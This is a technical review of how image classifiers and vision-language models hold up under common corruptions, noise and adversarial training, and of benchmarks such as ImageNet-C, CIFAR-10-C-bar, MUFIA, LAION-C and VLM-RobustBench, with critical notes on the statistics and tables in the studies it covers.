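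In the ablation, REVa⁻ differs from AugMix mainly in its attacked images, and its corruption error is higher in all six published pairs. The difference is 0.2 to 1.1 points, excluding the suspect DenseNet value. The attacked images thus did not reduce error on common corruptions, so the improvement in the last column of errors must come from the added corruptions.

### Uneven gains

Nuhu and colleagues compare the methods with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The test ranks the fifteen differences in error by size, then compares the total rank of the gains with the total rank of the losses. At the usual threshold of 0.05, REVa's advantage over AugMix is significant in four of the eight rows.

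For DenseNet on CIFAR-100-C, the average error fell by 3.8 points, but the p-value is 0.30. With fifteen pairs, a p-value that high is possible only if error rose on at least three corruption types, and on more if the increases were small. The same is true of the WideResNet. On these networks, REVa seems to have reduced error on some types and increased it on others, with a lower error on average.

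Even a low p-value is limited evidence here. The test includes the four corruption types used in training, which favours REVa. It also measures consistency across types, so it can't show whether a second training run would give the same result, and Nuhu and colleagues report no repeated runs. Some of the p-values for the attacks can't be right as described. With six attacks, the smallest possible value is 1/64, or about 0.016, but the published value for Swin is 0.00.

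### Training on noise alone

Rusak and colleagues show more clearly how far the gains from training on one type carry over, because they separate the noise types from the rest. They further trained an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise on half of the images in each batch. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, the error on ImageNet-C fell from 60.8% to 50.6%. On the twelve types other than noise, it fell from 57.7% to 52.9%. AugMix reached 49.6% on the same twelve, so training with a single kind of noise gave more than half of AugMix's improvement.

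These gains were uneven too. The error fell from 73% to 62% under glass blur and from 55% to 45% under pixelation, but rose from 54% to 56% in fog.

This seems to conflict with the experiments of Geirhos, Temme and colleagues, whose networks learned one distortion and failed on others. Rusak and colleagues note that those experiments used much stronger noise. They found that the strength matters a great deal, and that training with one well-chosen strength worked better on the other corruption types than mixing several.

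Kireev and colleagues found that the share of clean images also matters. When they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every training image, the network's loss was lowest at almost exactly that noise level and higher with either more or less noise. In an image with $d$ pixel values, nearly all Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ has a length close to $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. The noisy copies therefore lie on a thin shell around the original, and training on them does little to control the network's behaviour inside the shell. Leaving half of the images clean largely solved the problem. At the best noise level for each approach, the error on CIFAR-10-C was 15.0% with half the images noisy and 19.5% with all of them noisy.

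REVa's fixed severity of 3 might have caused the same problem, but AugMix's random blending probably prevents it, because the strength of each corruption varies from copy to copy and the loss still includes the clean images.

### From errors in noise to adversarial examples

REVa treats corruptions and attacks as separate weaknesses with separate remedies, but *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* argues that the two are closely connected, at least for Gaussian noise.

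Suppose the boundary between the right label and the wrong ones is flat near an image. Noise causes an error only if it carries the image across the boundary, and only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters. That part is a single normal random number with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies end up on the wrong side, the distance $d$ from the image to the boundary is therefore

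$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is the value below which a standard normal number falls with probability $\mu$. For an error of 1%, this value is −2.33, so at $\sigma = 0.1$ the boundary is 0.23 away. The noise itself has a typical length of $0.1\times\sqrt{3072}$, or 5.5, on a CIFAR image. An attacker who moves straight towards the boundary needs a change about 24 times shorter than the noise, which mostly runs parallel to it.

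Used in reverse, the formula shows that adversarial examples are hard to rule out. For a flat boundary to be at least 0.5 away (the Euclidean budget that RobustBench uses for CIFAR-10), the error rate at $\sigma = 0.1$ must be below about 3 in 10 million. A tester who makes 50 neighbours of each image cannot measure a rate that low.

Real boundaries aren't flat, so the paper compares the formula with measurements. For many test images, it measures the noise level that gives an error rate of 1% and the distance to the nearest error that PGD can find. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, most images came close to the predicted relation. In one example, 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda were classified as a miniature poodle. If the boundary between the two classes were flat, it would be 0.246 away, and a targeted attack reached "miniature poodle" at 0.189. An attack that allowed any wrong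 label found an error much closer, at 0.024, so the formula for one class doesn't give the distance to the nearest error in any class.

This result supports one part of Nuhu and colleagues' procedure. If the boundaries are flat, ranking images by how often noise makes the network err gives the same order as ranking them by distance to the boundary. Weak samples would then also be the images most vulnerable to a small attack.

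The connection also provides a simple check on claims of adversarial robustness. The paper tested several published defences that other researchers had already broken, and none of them did better in Gaussian noise than an undefended network. A claim that a defence withstands attacks is suspect if the defence doesn't improve performance in noise. This check doesn't work for REVa's networks, because they were trained on Gaussian noise and would do better in it whether or not they withstood attacks.

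In one exception, an adversarially trained MNIST network had an error rate of 72.5% when random pixels turned black, compared with 18.6% for a standard network. The adversarially trained network had learned to round pixel values, which doesn't help against large changes to a few pixels.

### Adversarial training can hurt in fog

The formula links attacks to Gaussian noise and makes no prediction about fog. On CIFAR-10-C, the same paper compared a standard WideResNet with the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues and with one trained on Gaussian noise of up to $\sigma = 0.1$. These are some of its results, converted to errors:

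| Corruption | Standard | Adversarial training | Noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 40.7% | 17.2% | 8.2% |
| Glass blur | 48.9% | 19.8% | 20.4% |
| JPEG compression | 22.8% | 14.6% | 10.0% |
| Motion blur | 18.8% | 19.5% | 28.4% |
| Fog | 9.6% | 27.3% | 28.5% |
| Contrast | 7.8% | 23.0% | 41.1% |
| Average of 15 types, without Gaussian noise | 23.7% | 19.1% | 18.8% |

Adversarial training and noise training both lower the average error but nearly triple the error on foggy images. At the highest severity of low contrast, the error rises from 14.3% to 44.7% with adversarial training and to 80.6% with noise training.

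On ImageNet-C, Rusak and colleagues found that adversarial training raised the average error from 60.8% to 70.9% for a ResNet-50 and from 55.0% to 65.0% for a ResNet-152. The ResNet-152's error rose from 50.9% to 95.4% on images with fog and from 57.2% to 90.7% on images with low contrast, but fell slightly on images with snow or pixelation.

Training on noise gave mild protection against adversarial attacks. The noise-trained ResNet-50 labelled 28.1% of attacked images correctly, compared with 18.1% for the standard network and 58.5% for an adversarially trained one. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about a quarter of one step on the 0 to 255 scale.

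Retraining can therefore create a new weakness. In Nuhu and colleagues' tests, fog was among the mildest corruptions for the standard CIFAR networks, so a developer who looked only at the original failures would have no reason to check it again. Every corruption type has to be retested after retraining. Nuhu and colleagues publish only averages for most of their retrained networks, which would hide any rise in fog errors.

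### The choice of budget

Kireev and colleagues argue that earlier studies found adversarial training unhelpful because they used networks trained to resist strong attacks and never adjusted the perturbation budget. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several budgets. Its error on CIFAR-10-C was 25.5% with standard training, 17.3% with a budget of 1/255, and 26.2% with the usual 8/255. A larger budget lowers accuracy on clean images, and this loss eventually outweighs the gain in robustness.

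They also tried limiting the Euclidean length of the change. A limit of 0.1 worked well, although common corruptions typically move an image at least about ten times as far. This version improved the average for each of the noise, blur, weather and digital categories, but results on fog and contrast still got worse.

The improvement was small on the larger photographs of ImageNet-100-C, where the best budget reduced the error only from 52.5% to 51.6%. Kireev and colleagues also picked their budgets using the fifteen test corruptions, which could make the results look better than they should, but they report the same outcome when picking them on the benchmark's validation corruptions. Their results are compatible with those of Rusak and colleagues, since strong adversarial training can do serious harm on ImageNet while weak adversarial training helps a lot on CIFAR and a little on larger images.

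REVa uses the strong setting for CIFAR, 8/255, which fits with REVa⁻ doing slightly worse than AugMix on corruptions. Training with a weaker attack might do better. Kireev and colleagues combined AugMix with small adversarial changes to both the pixels and the network's internal features. This lowered the error from 11.4% to 10.4% on CIFAR-10-C and from 40.7% to 38.9% on ImageNet-100-C, without training on any of the fifteen corruptions. But a network trained against small changes will probably not withstand an attack at 8/255, so a developer who needs robustness to both corruptions and strong attacks may have to give up some of each.

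### Testing again after the repair

After retraining, the corrupted training images can no longer show whether the repair worked. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* measured how misleading they can be for Gaussian noise. WideResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with noise at one level had these errors on images with the same noise:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Error on noisy training images | Error on noisy test images |
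|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.0% | 5.2% |
| 0.075 | 0.0% | 9.6% |
| 0.15 | 0.1% | 22.5% |
| 0.25 | 0.6% | 37.8% |

The noise was fresh each time, so the network never saw the same noisy copy twice during retraining. It still learned to recognise almost every training picture at every noise level, but it misclassifies more than a third of new pictures when the noise is strongest.

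## How well these errors predict failures on new images and new corruptions

A network in use has to classify new images, some with distortions that no test includes, such as glare or a scratched lens. An error profile covers fifteen synthetic corruptions and a few attacks, so it is useful outside the test only if errors on those predict errors on other changes. The evidence is mixed, but much of it suggests that a profile predicts errors well when the new changes resemble the tested ones and poorly otherwise.

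### Slides from other hospitals

The most encouraging result comes from medicine. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2022) chose nine distortions that occur when laboratories prepare and scan tissue: JPEG compression, pixelation, defocus blur, motion blur, pen marks, air bubbles, and changes of brightness, saturation and hue. They applied each at five severities to validation images, not training images, from two datasets. PatchCamelyon contains small patches of tissue with or without metastatic cancer. LocalTCT contains cells from cervical screening, and its test images come from more than six hospitals that supplied no training or validation images.

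Experts looked at 135 corrupted patches from each dataset. They thought 127 of the PatchCamelyon patches and 130 of the LocalTCT patches were likely to occur in practice. They could still correctly classify 118 PatchCamelyon patches and 127 LocalTCT patches.

Zhang and colleagues then correlated two validation errors with the error on test images. Each correlation uses 30 points, apparently ten convolutional networks trained three times each.

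| Dataset | Clean validation error with test error | Corrupted validation error with test error |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCamelyon | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| LocalTCT | −0.02 | 0.45 |

(The paper's introduction attributes the second row to PatchCamelyon, but its results section gives the figures as above.)

On LocalTCT, the clean error was useless for choosing a network for the new hospitals, and the corrupted error was of some use. The corrupted error's correlation of 0.45 with test error accounts for about a fifth of the variation in test error. With 30 independent points, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.1 and 0.7, and the uncertainty is probably greater here because three runs of the same design aren't fully independent. The clean error was also unlikely to predict test error well because it varied so little between designs. Eight of the ten have clean errors between 12.6%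 and 13.5%, whereas the corrupted errors range from 26.4% to 32.9%.

These results support using corrupted images to choose between networks, but they don't establish whether corrupted *training* images would also work. The results are also averages over all nine distortions, so they don't show that a network with a high error under synthetic blur will fail on blurred slides from a new hospital.

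### Corruptions chosen to be different

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, tested whether gains on the standard corruptions extend to dissimilar ones. They needed a measure of similarity first. They took a network with ordinary training and recorded how an alteration $t$ changes its features $\hat f$, averaged over a fixed sample of images:

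$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big].$$

Two alterations are similar if they change the network's features in similar ways, even if the code that produces them has nothing in common. For example, a blend of several shifted copies of a picture looks much like motion blur. Networks trained on such blends did better on motion-blurred images, although their training alterations included no blur.

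Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and assembled many candidate sets from them. They kept the average error of an ordinary network close to its error on the standard benchmark, so that the new images would be different without being harder. They then selected the ten types farthest from the standard ones, including ripples, sparkles, checkerboards of covered squares and the colour fringes of a cheap lens. The new sets are called CIFAR-10-$\bar{\text{C}}$ and ImageNet-$\bar{\text{C}}$. These are the errors of a WideResNet on CIFAR-10:

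| Training | Standard corruptions | Dissimilar corruptions | Share of the gain that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.0% | 27.1% | – |
| AutoAugment (edits chosen to improve clean accuracy) | 19.4% | 21.0% | 80% |
| AugMix | 11.1% | 16.0% | 70% |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 17.0% | 23.8% | 33% |

Patch Gaussian beats AutoAugment on the standard corruptions but loses to it on the new ones. It even raised the network's error under colour fringes from 42.9% to 59.5%. On ImageNet, its gain shrank from 8.8 points to 1.1. Five networks whose robustness doesn't come mainly from altered training images showed no consistent rise in error, so the new corruptions aren't simply harder for all networks.

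To test whether similarity explains the pattern, Mintun and colleagues trained networks with all 512 combinations of nine simple edits. For each combination, they sampled 100,000 alterations and measured the distance from a test corruption to the nearest alteration. This distance and the error had a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 standard corruptions. The nearest alteration matters more than the average one because a network needs few relevant examples. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error under impulse noise stayed low until the share of noisy images was almost zero.

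This helps explain why Nuhu and colleagues' retrained AllConvNet got worse under motion blur and defocus blur on CIFAR-100-C, even though they had added glass blur to represent the blur group. In Mintun and colleagues' measurements, glass blur behaves more like noise, probably because it shuffles pixels. Gaussian noise was also among the four added types, so two of the four may have covered nearly the same weakness, and none covered ordinary blur. Grouping corruptions by their effect on the features, instead of by name, might have avoided this.

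Mintun and colleagues recommend holding out *types* of corruption as carefully as images. They consider the four extra corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich provide for validation too similar to the main fifteen for this purpose. Spatter and saturation, two of the four, would therefore be a weaker check on a retrained network than ripples or sparkles.

### Searching for a corruption that fools the network

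Any fixed list leaves something out. Machiraju, Herzog and Frossard (2023), in *Frequency-Based Vulnerability Analysis of Deep Learning Models against Image Corruptions*, instead search for a damaging corruption with an algorithm called MUFIA. It works on the brightness of the image and leaves the colour information alone. A standard transform, also used in JPEG compression, rewrites each block of pixels as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. MUFIA multiplies the strength of each pattern by an adjustable number:

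$$\hat y_b = Q \odot y_b,$$

where $y_b$ lists the pattern strengths in block $b$, $Q$ holds the multipliers and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The same $Q$ applies to every block. If all its entries are 1, the picture stays as it was. Smaller entries for the fine patterns blur it, and a change to the coarsest pattern makes it lighter or darker.

The algorithm adjusts $Q$ over 100 steps to reduce

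$$\max\big(\cos(f(\hat x), c) + \kappa,\ 0\big) + \lambda\big(1-\cos(D(\hat x), D(x))\big).$$

The first term falls as the network's scores $f(\hat x)$ point away from the correct label $c$. The second keeps the pattern strengths $D(\hat x)$ of the altered image close to those of the original. Machiraju and colleagues applied MUFIA to ordinary networks and to networks with good results on the standard corruptions:

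| Dataset and network | Clean error | Standard corruptions | MUFIA | Perceptual distance under MUFIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 4.8% | 26.5% | 100% | 0.076 |
| CIFAR-10, AugMix | 4.2% | 10.9% | 100% | 0.119 |
| CIFAR-10, CARD (a group of pruned networks) | 3.4% | 7.2% | 61.3% | 0.181 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 23.3% | 60.5% | 99.3% | 0.196 |
| ImageNet, AugMix | 22.7% | 50.7% | 99.6% | 0.243 |
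| ImageNet, DeiT-B (a transformer) | 18.6% | 32.5% | 93.3% | 0.221 |

The last column gives LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look. LPIPS averages about 0.13 for the standard corruptions and reaches about 0.45, so MUFIA's changes are similar in size. Most of MUFIA's changes look like a soft blur combined with a change in brightness.

MUFIA raises the AugMix networks' error to 100%, but it has no fixed limit on how much it can change an image. Fooling these networks took larger changes than fooling the ordinary ones, which suggests that some robustness remains. With the setting used here ($\kappa = 0.99$), the search continues after the predicted label has changed, so the published distances probably overstate how much change was necessary.

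MUFIA also chooses a separate filter for each image, as an attack does, whereas a dirty lens affects every image in much the same way. The results show that harmful combinations of blur and brightness exist near most images, but they give little indication of how often a camera will produce them. A developer could turn the search into an ordinary corruption test by finding typical filters on one set of images and applying them unchanged to another.

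### New photographs

Natural variation poses a harder problem because nobody designed it. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. One of their natural test sets was ImageNetV2, which contains new photographs collected in much the same way as the original test set. People do about equally well on both sets, but every model does worse on the new one.

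More accurate models lose accuracy too, yet usually stay ahead. If one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%, the second is still more accurate on the new images, although it lost far more. Taori and colleagues therefore compare each model with what its clean accuracy would predict. Let $\text{acc}_1$ be its accuracy on the original test set and $\text{acc}_2$ its accuracy on the new one. Its *effective robustness* is

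$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f)),$$

where $\beta$ is a curve fitted to 78 models without special robustness training. On ImageNetV2 these models lie almost exactly on the curve, so clean accuracy alone predicts their results.

Among the other models, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, and for adversarial attacks the correlation was −0.05. So if a tester already knows a model's clean accuracy, its average error on corrupted images adds little information about its accuracy on ImageNetV2. A few individual corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted results on new datasets better than the average did, but training on them didn't make a model much more robust on those datasets.

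In the pathology test, the corrupted error predicted more than the clean error. One likely reason is that scanners and stains differ between hospitals in hue, brightness and focus, which are among the nine distortions in that test. ImageNetV2, by contrast, contains ordinary photographs, and a network's error in synthetic fog has little relevance to them. None of Taori and colleagues' seven natural test sets consists of photographs taken in bad weather or with a faulty camera. Their results therefore count against treating an average corruption score as a measure of general robustness, but they don't show whether errors in synthetic fog predict errors in real fog.

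Resistance to attacks did carry over in a test on video frames. Taori and colleagues tested each model on the frame it classified worst among near-identical neighbours. In one dataset, adversarially trained networks lost an average of 6.7 points less accuracy than expected. But they were still 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frame than an ordinary ResNet-50, because they were much less accurate to begin with.

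The paper that introduced ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, reached a more hopeful conclusion about synthetic training. Taori and colleagues confirm part of it, finding that a network trained with AugMix and a related method did 11.2 points better on ImageNet-R than its accuracy on clean images predicts. Mintun and colleagues suggest that the two groups disagree because their natural images differ in how closely they resemble the synthetic alterations. This is plausible, but they didn't measure the resemblance.

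Training on larger and more varied data was the main exception to the negative result, but it helped unevenly. In the best case, it cut the accuracy loss on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images gained nothing beyond its higher clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues likewise find, on newer networks, that robustness to corruptions doesn't necessarily grow with the size of the model or its training set. Their survey also lists corruption benchmarks meant to be more realistic, such as ImageNet-3DCC, which uses the scene's geometry to place fog and blur.

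### Models that have already seen the corruptions

A classifier may score well on the standard corruptions because it saw similar damage in web pictures during training. The same may be true of some natural test sets. According to later work cited by Li and colleagues, datasets that differ in style from ordinary photographs overlap with the web collection LAION-400M.

Li and colleagues built the LAION-C benchmark in response, starting from 4,368 ImageNet test photographs in 16 broad classes. They applied six artificial distortions at five levels each, producing 131,040 images, and tested 58 models and 19 people. The table shows errors for four of the distortions: mosaics of smaller pictures, bent vertical lines, "glitches" that displace parts of the image, and a checkerboard of light and dark squares.

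| Model or viewer | Mosaic | Vertical lines | Glitches | Checkerboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet only | 72.0% | 81.2% | 79.2% | 76.6% |
| ConvNeXt-XXL, pre-trained on LAION | 47.0% | 46.6% | 28.2% | 22.6% |
| ViT-L, pre-trained by OpenAI | 47.4% | 50.2% | 31.8% | 1.4% |
| EVA-02-L | 46.4% | 41.8% | 21.8% | 6.4% |
| GPT-4o | 57.2% | 54.6% | 34.9% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 65.1% | 63.0% | 53.8% | 15.6% |
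| Average person | 49.2% | 56.4% | 29.0% | 46.9% |
| Best person | 42.0% | 44.7% | 21.3% | 36.6% |

(The other two distortions, geometric shapes and stickers, are missing here because the published tables conflict. For one network under geometric shapes, one table gives an accuracy of 64.4%, while the five levels in another average 12.3%.)

The networks with web-scale training do far better than the ResNet-50 on distortions they have probably never seen, so exposure can't fully explain their robustness. ConvNeXt-XXL and ViT-L have almost the same clean accuracy on ImageNet and similar errors on three of the distortions, but they differ by 21 points on the checkerboard. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, so their results are weak evidence about current commercial models.

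Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, Kendall's rank correlation between these results and those on ImageNet-C was 0.66, which means that the two benchmarks rank roughly 83% of pairs of models in the same order. That agreement is useful for choosing a model, but some of it surely comes from clean accuracy, since models that are more accurate on clean images tend to do better on both.

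The high errors on LAION-C are weaker evidence of novelty than they seem, because Li and colleagues favoured distortions that models found hard and set the strongest level of each one at the point where either people or one particular network did no better than guessing. Mintun and colleagues matched the difficulty of their new set to that of the old one, which makes the effect of dissimilarity easier to see.

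Li and colleagues checked whether the distorted pictures still contain enough information to classify them. They trained a large network further on more than 336,000 distorted images made from the ImageNet training set. Its error on the distorted test photographs fell from 48.8% to 6.4% under vertical lines and from 54.8% to 19.4% under mosaics, but was still 52.3% under the strongest mosaics. The same check would help with severity 5 of the standard corruptions, because if a network trained on that exact corruption can't classify the images, failures on them aren't evidence of a weakness.

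### Current vision-language models

Models that answer written questions about pictures have weaknesses that the fifteen corruption types would miss. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested open models from four families, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, under 133 settings of 49 alterations. On 869 questions from MMBench, which mostly require looking at the picture, the nine models in the main comparison had clean accuracy between 85% and 91%. They often coped well with noise and compression. Their largest losses, of up to 34 percentage points, came from geometric distortion and from *resampling*, which changes an image's resolution. Turning the picture upside down lowered accuracy more than 39 of the 42 graded corruptions did at their highest strength.

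Glass blur, a main weakness of the small CIFAR networks, is also a main weakness of these much larger models, which have a different design. At its lowest severity, it lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on average, while the strongest darkening lowered it by 1.6. Some of what testers learned from small classifiers therefore seems to apply to the larger models.

The profile also depends on the questions. Inverting the colours lowered accuracy by 10.1 points on MMBench but only 1.4 on MMMU-Pro, a set of college-style problems. Saxena and colleagues explain such differences by the *visual gain*, which is how much accuracy falls when the image is removed. It is 44 to 51 points on MMBench and 7 to 17 on MMMU-Pro, so models have less accuracy to lose on MMMU-Pro when the image is corrupted. On average, the corruptions raised one small model's accuracy on MMMU-Pro by about half a point.

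Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, found a similar effect across 13 models. Mild corruption can raise accuracy because some wrong answers become right, while the model's confidence becomes less reliable. Like Nuhu and colleagues, they selected images on which corruption changes the predictions. To keep the two kinds of change apart, they report separate results for images the model got right before corruption and images it got wrong, which any tester could do.

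Accuracy may also predict robustness less well for these models than it did for Taori and colleagues' classifiers. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark with 14 corruptions and seven sets of questions, on which accuracy and robustness were only weakly correlated.

### When the training images are private or too many to search

For CIFAR-10, "corrupted training images" has a clear meaning. The network was trained on each original image and, if its training data was clean, never on the corruption. With web-scale training, it is uncertain whether the training data included the original or the corruption.

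If a developer has trained a web-scale model further on ImageNet, as with most of the large networks in Li and colleagues' tests, a tester can corrupt the ImageNet training images, since the model is known to have trained on them. But these images come only from the last stage of training, and similar corruptions may have appeared in the earlier stage.

If the collection is public but huge, a random sample gives a good estimate of the average error. Ranking all the images is harder. With 400 million images and 50 neighbours of each, it would take 20 billion runs of the network, so the tester would have to rank within a sample. Web pictures also come with captions instead of class labels, so someone has to label the sample, or the tester has to count how often the model changes its answer. That count misses mistakes the model makes on the originals.

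When a company keeps its training set private, outsiders can't tell whether a given picture was in it. Testers can take new photographs to get images the model hasn't trained on, but they have no equally reliable way to get images it has trained on. They can still look for images where corruption changes the model's answer, since comparing its answers on each picture and its corrupted copy works whether or not the model trained on the original.

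A good score is harder to interpret, because a tester who can't see the training data can't tell whether the model is robust or was trained on similar corruptions. Inventing a new distortion helps until models are trained on it. Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on LAION-C, but the dataset is public, and outsiders can't check whether a private training set includes it.
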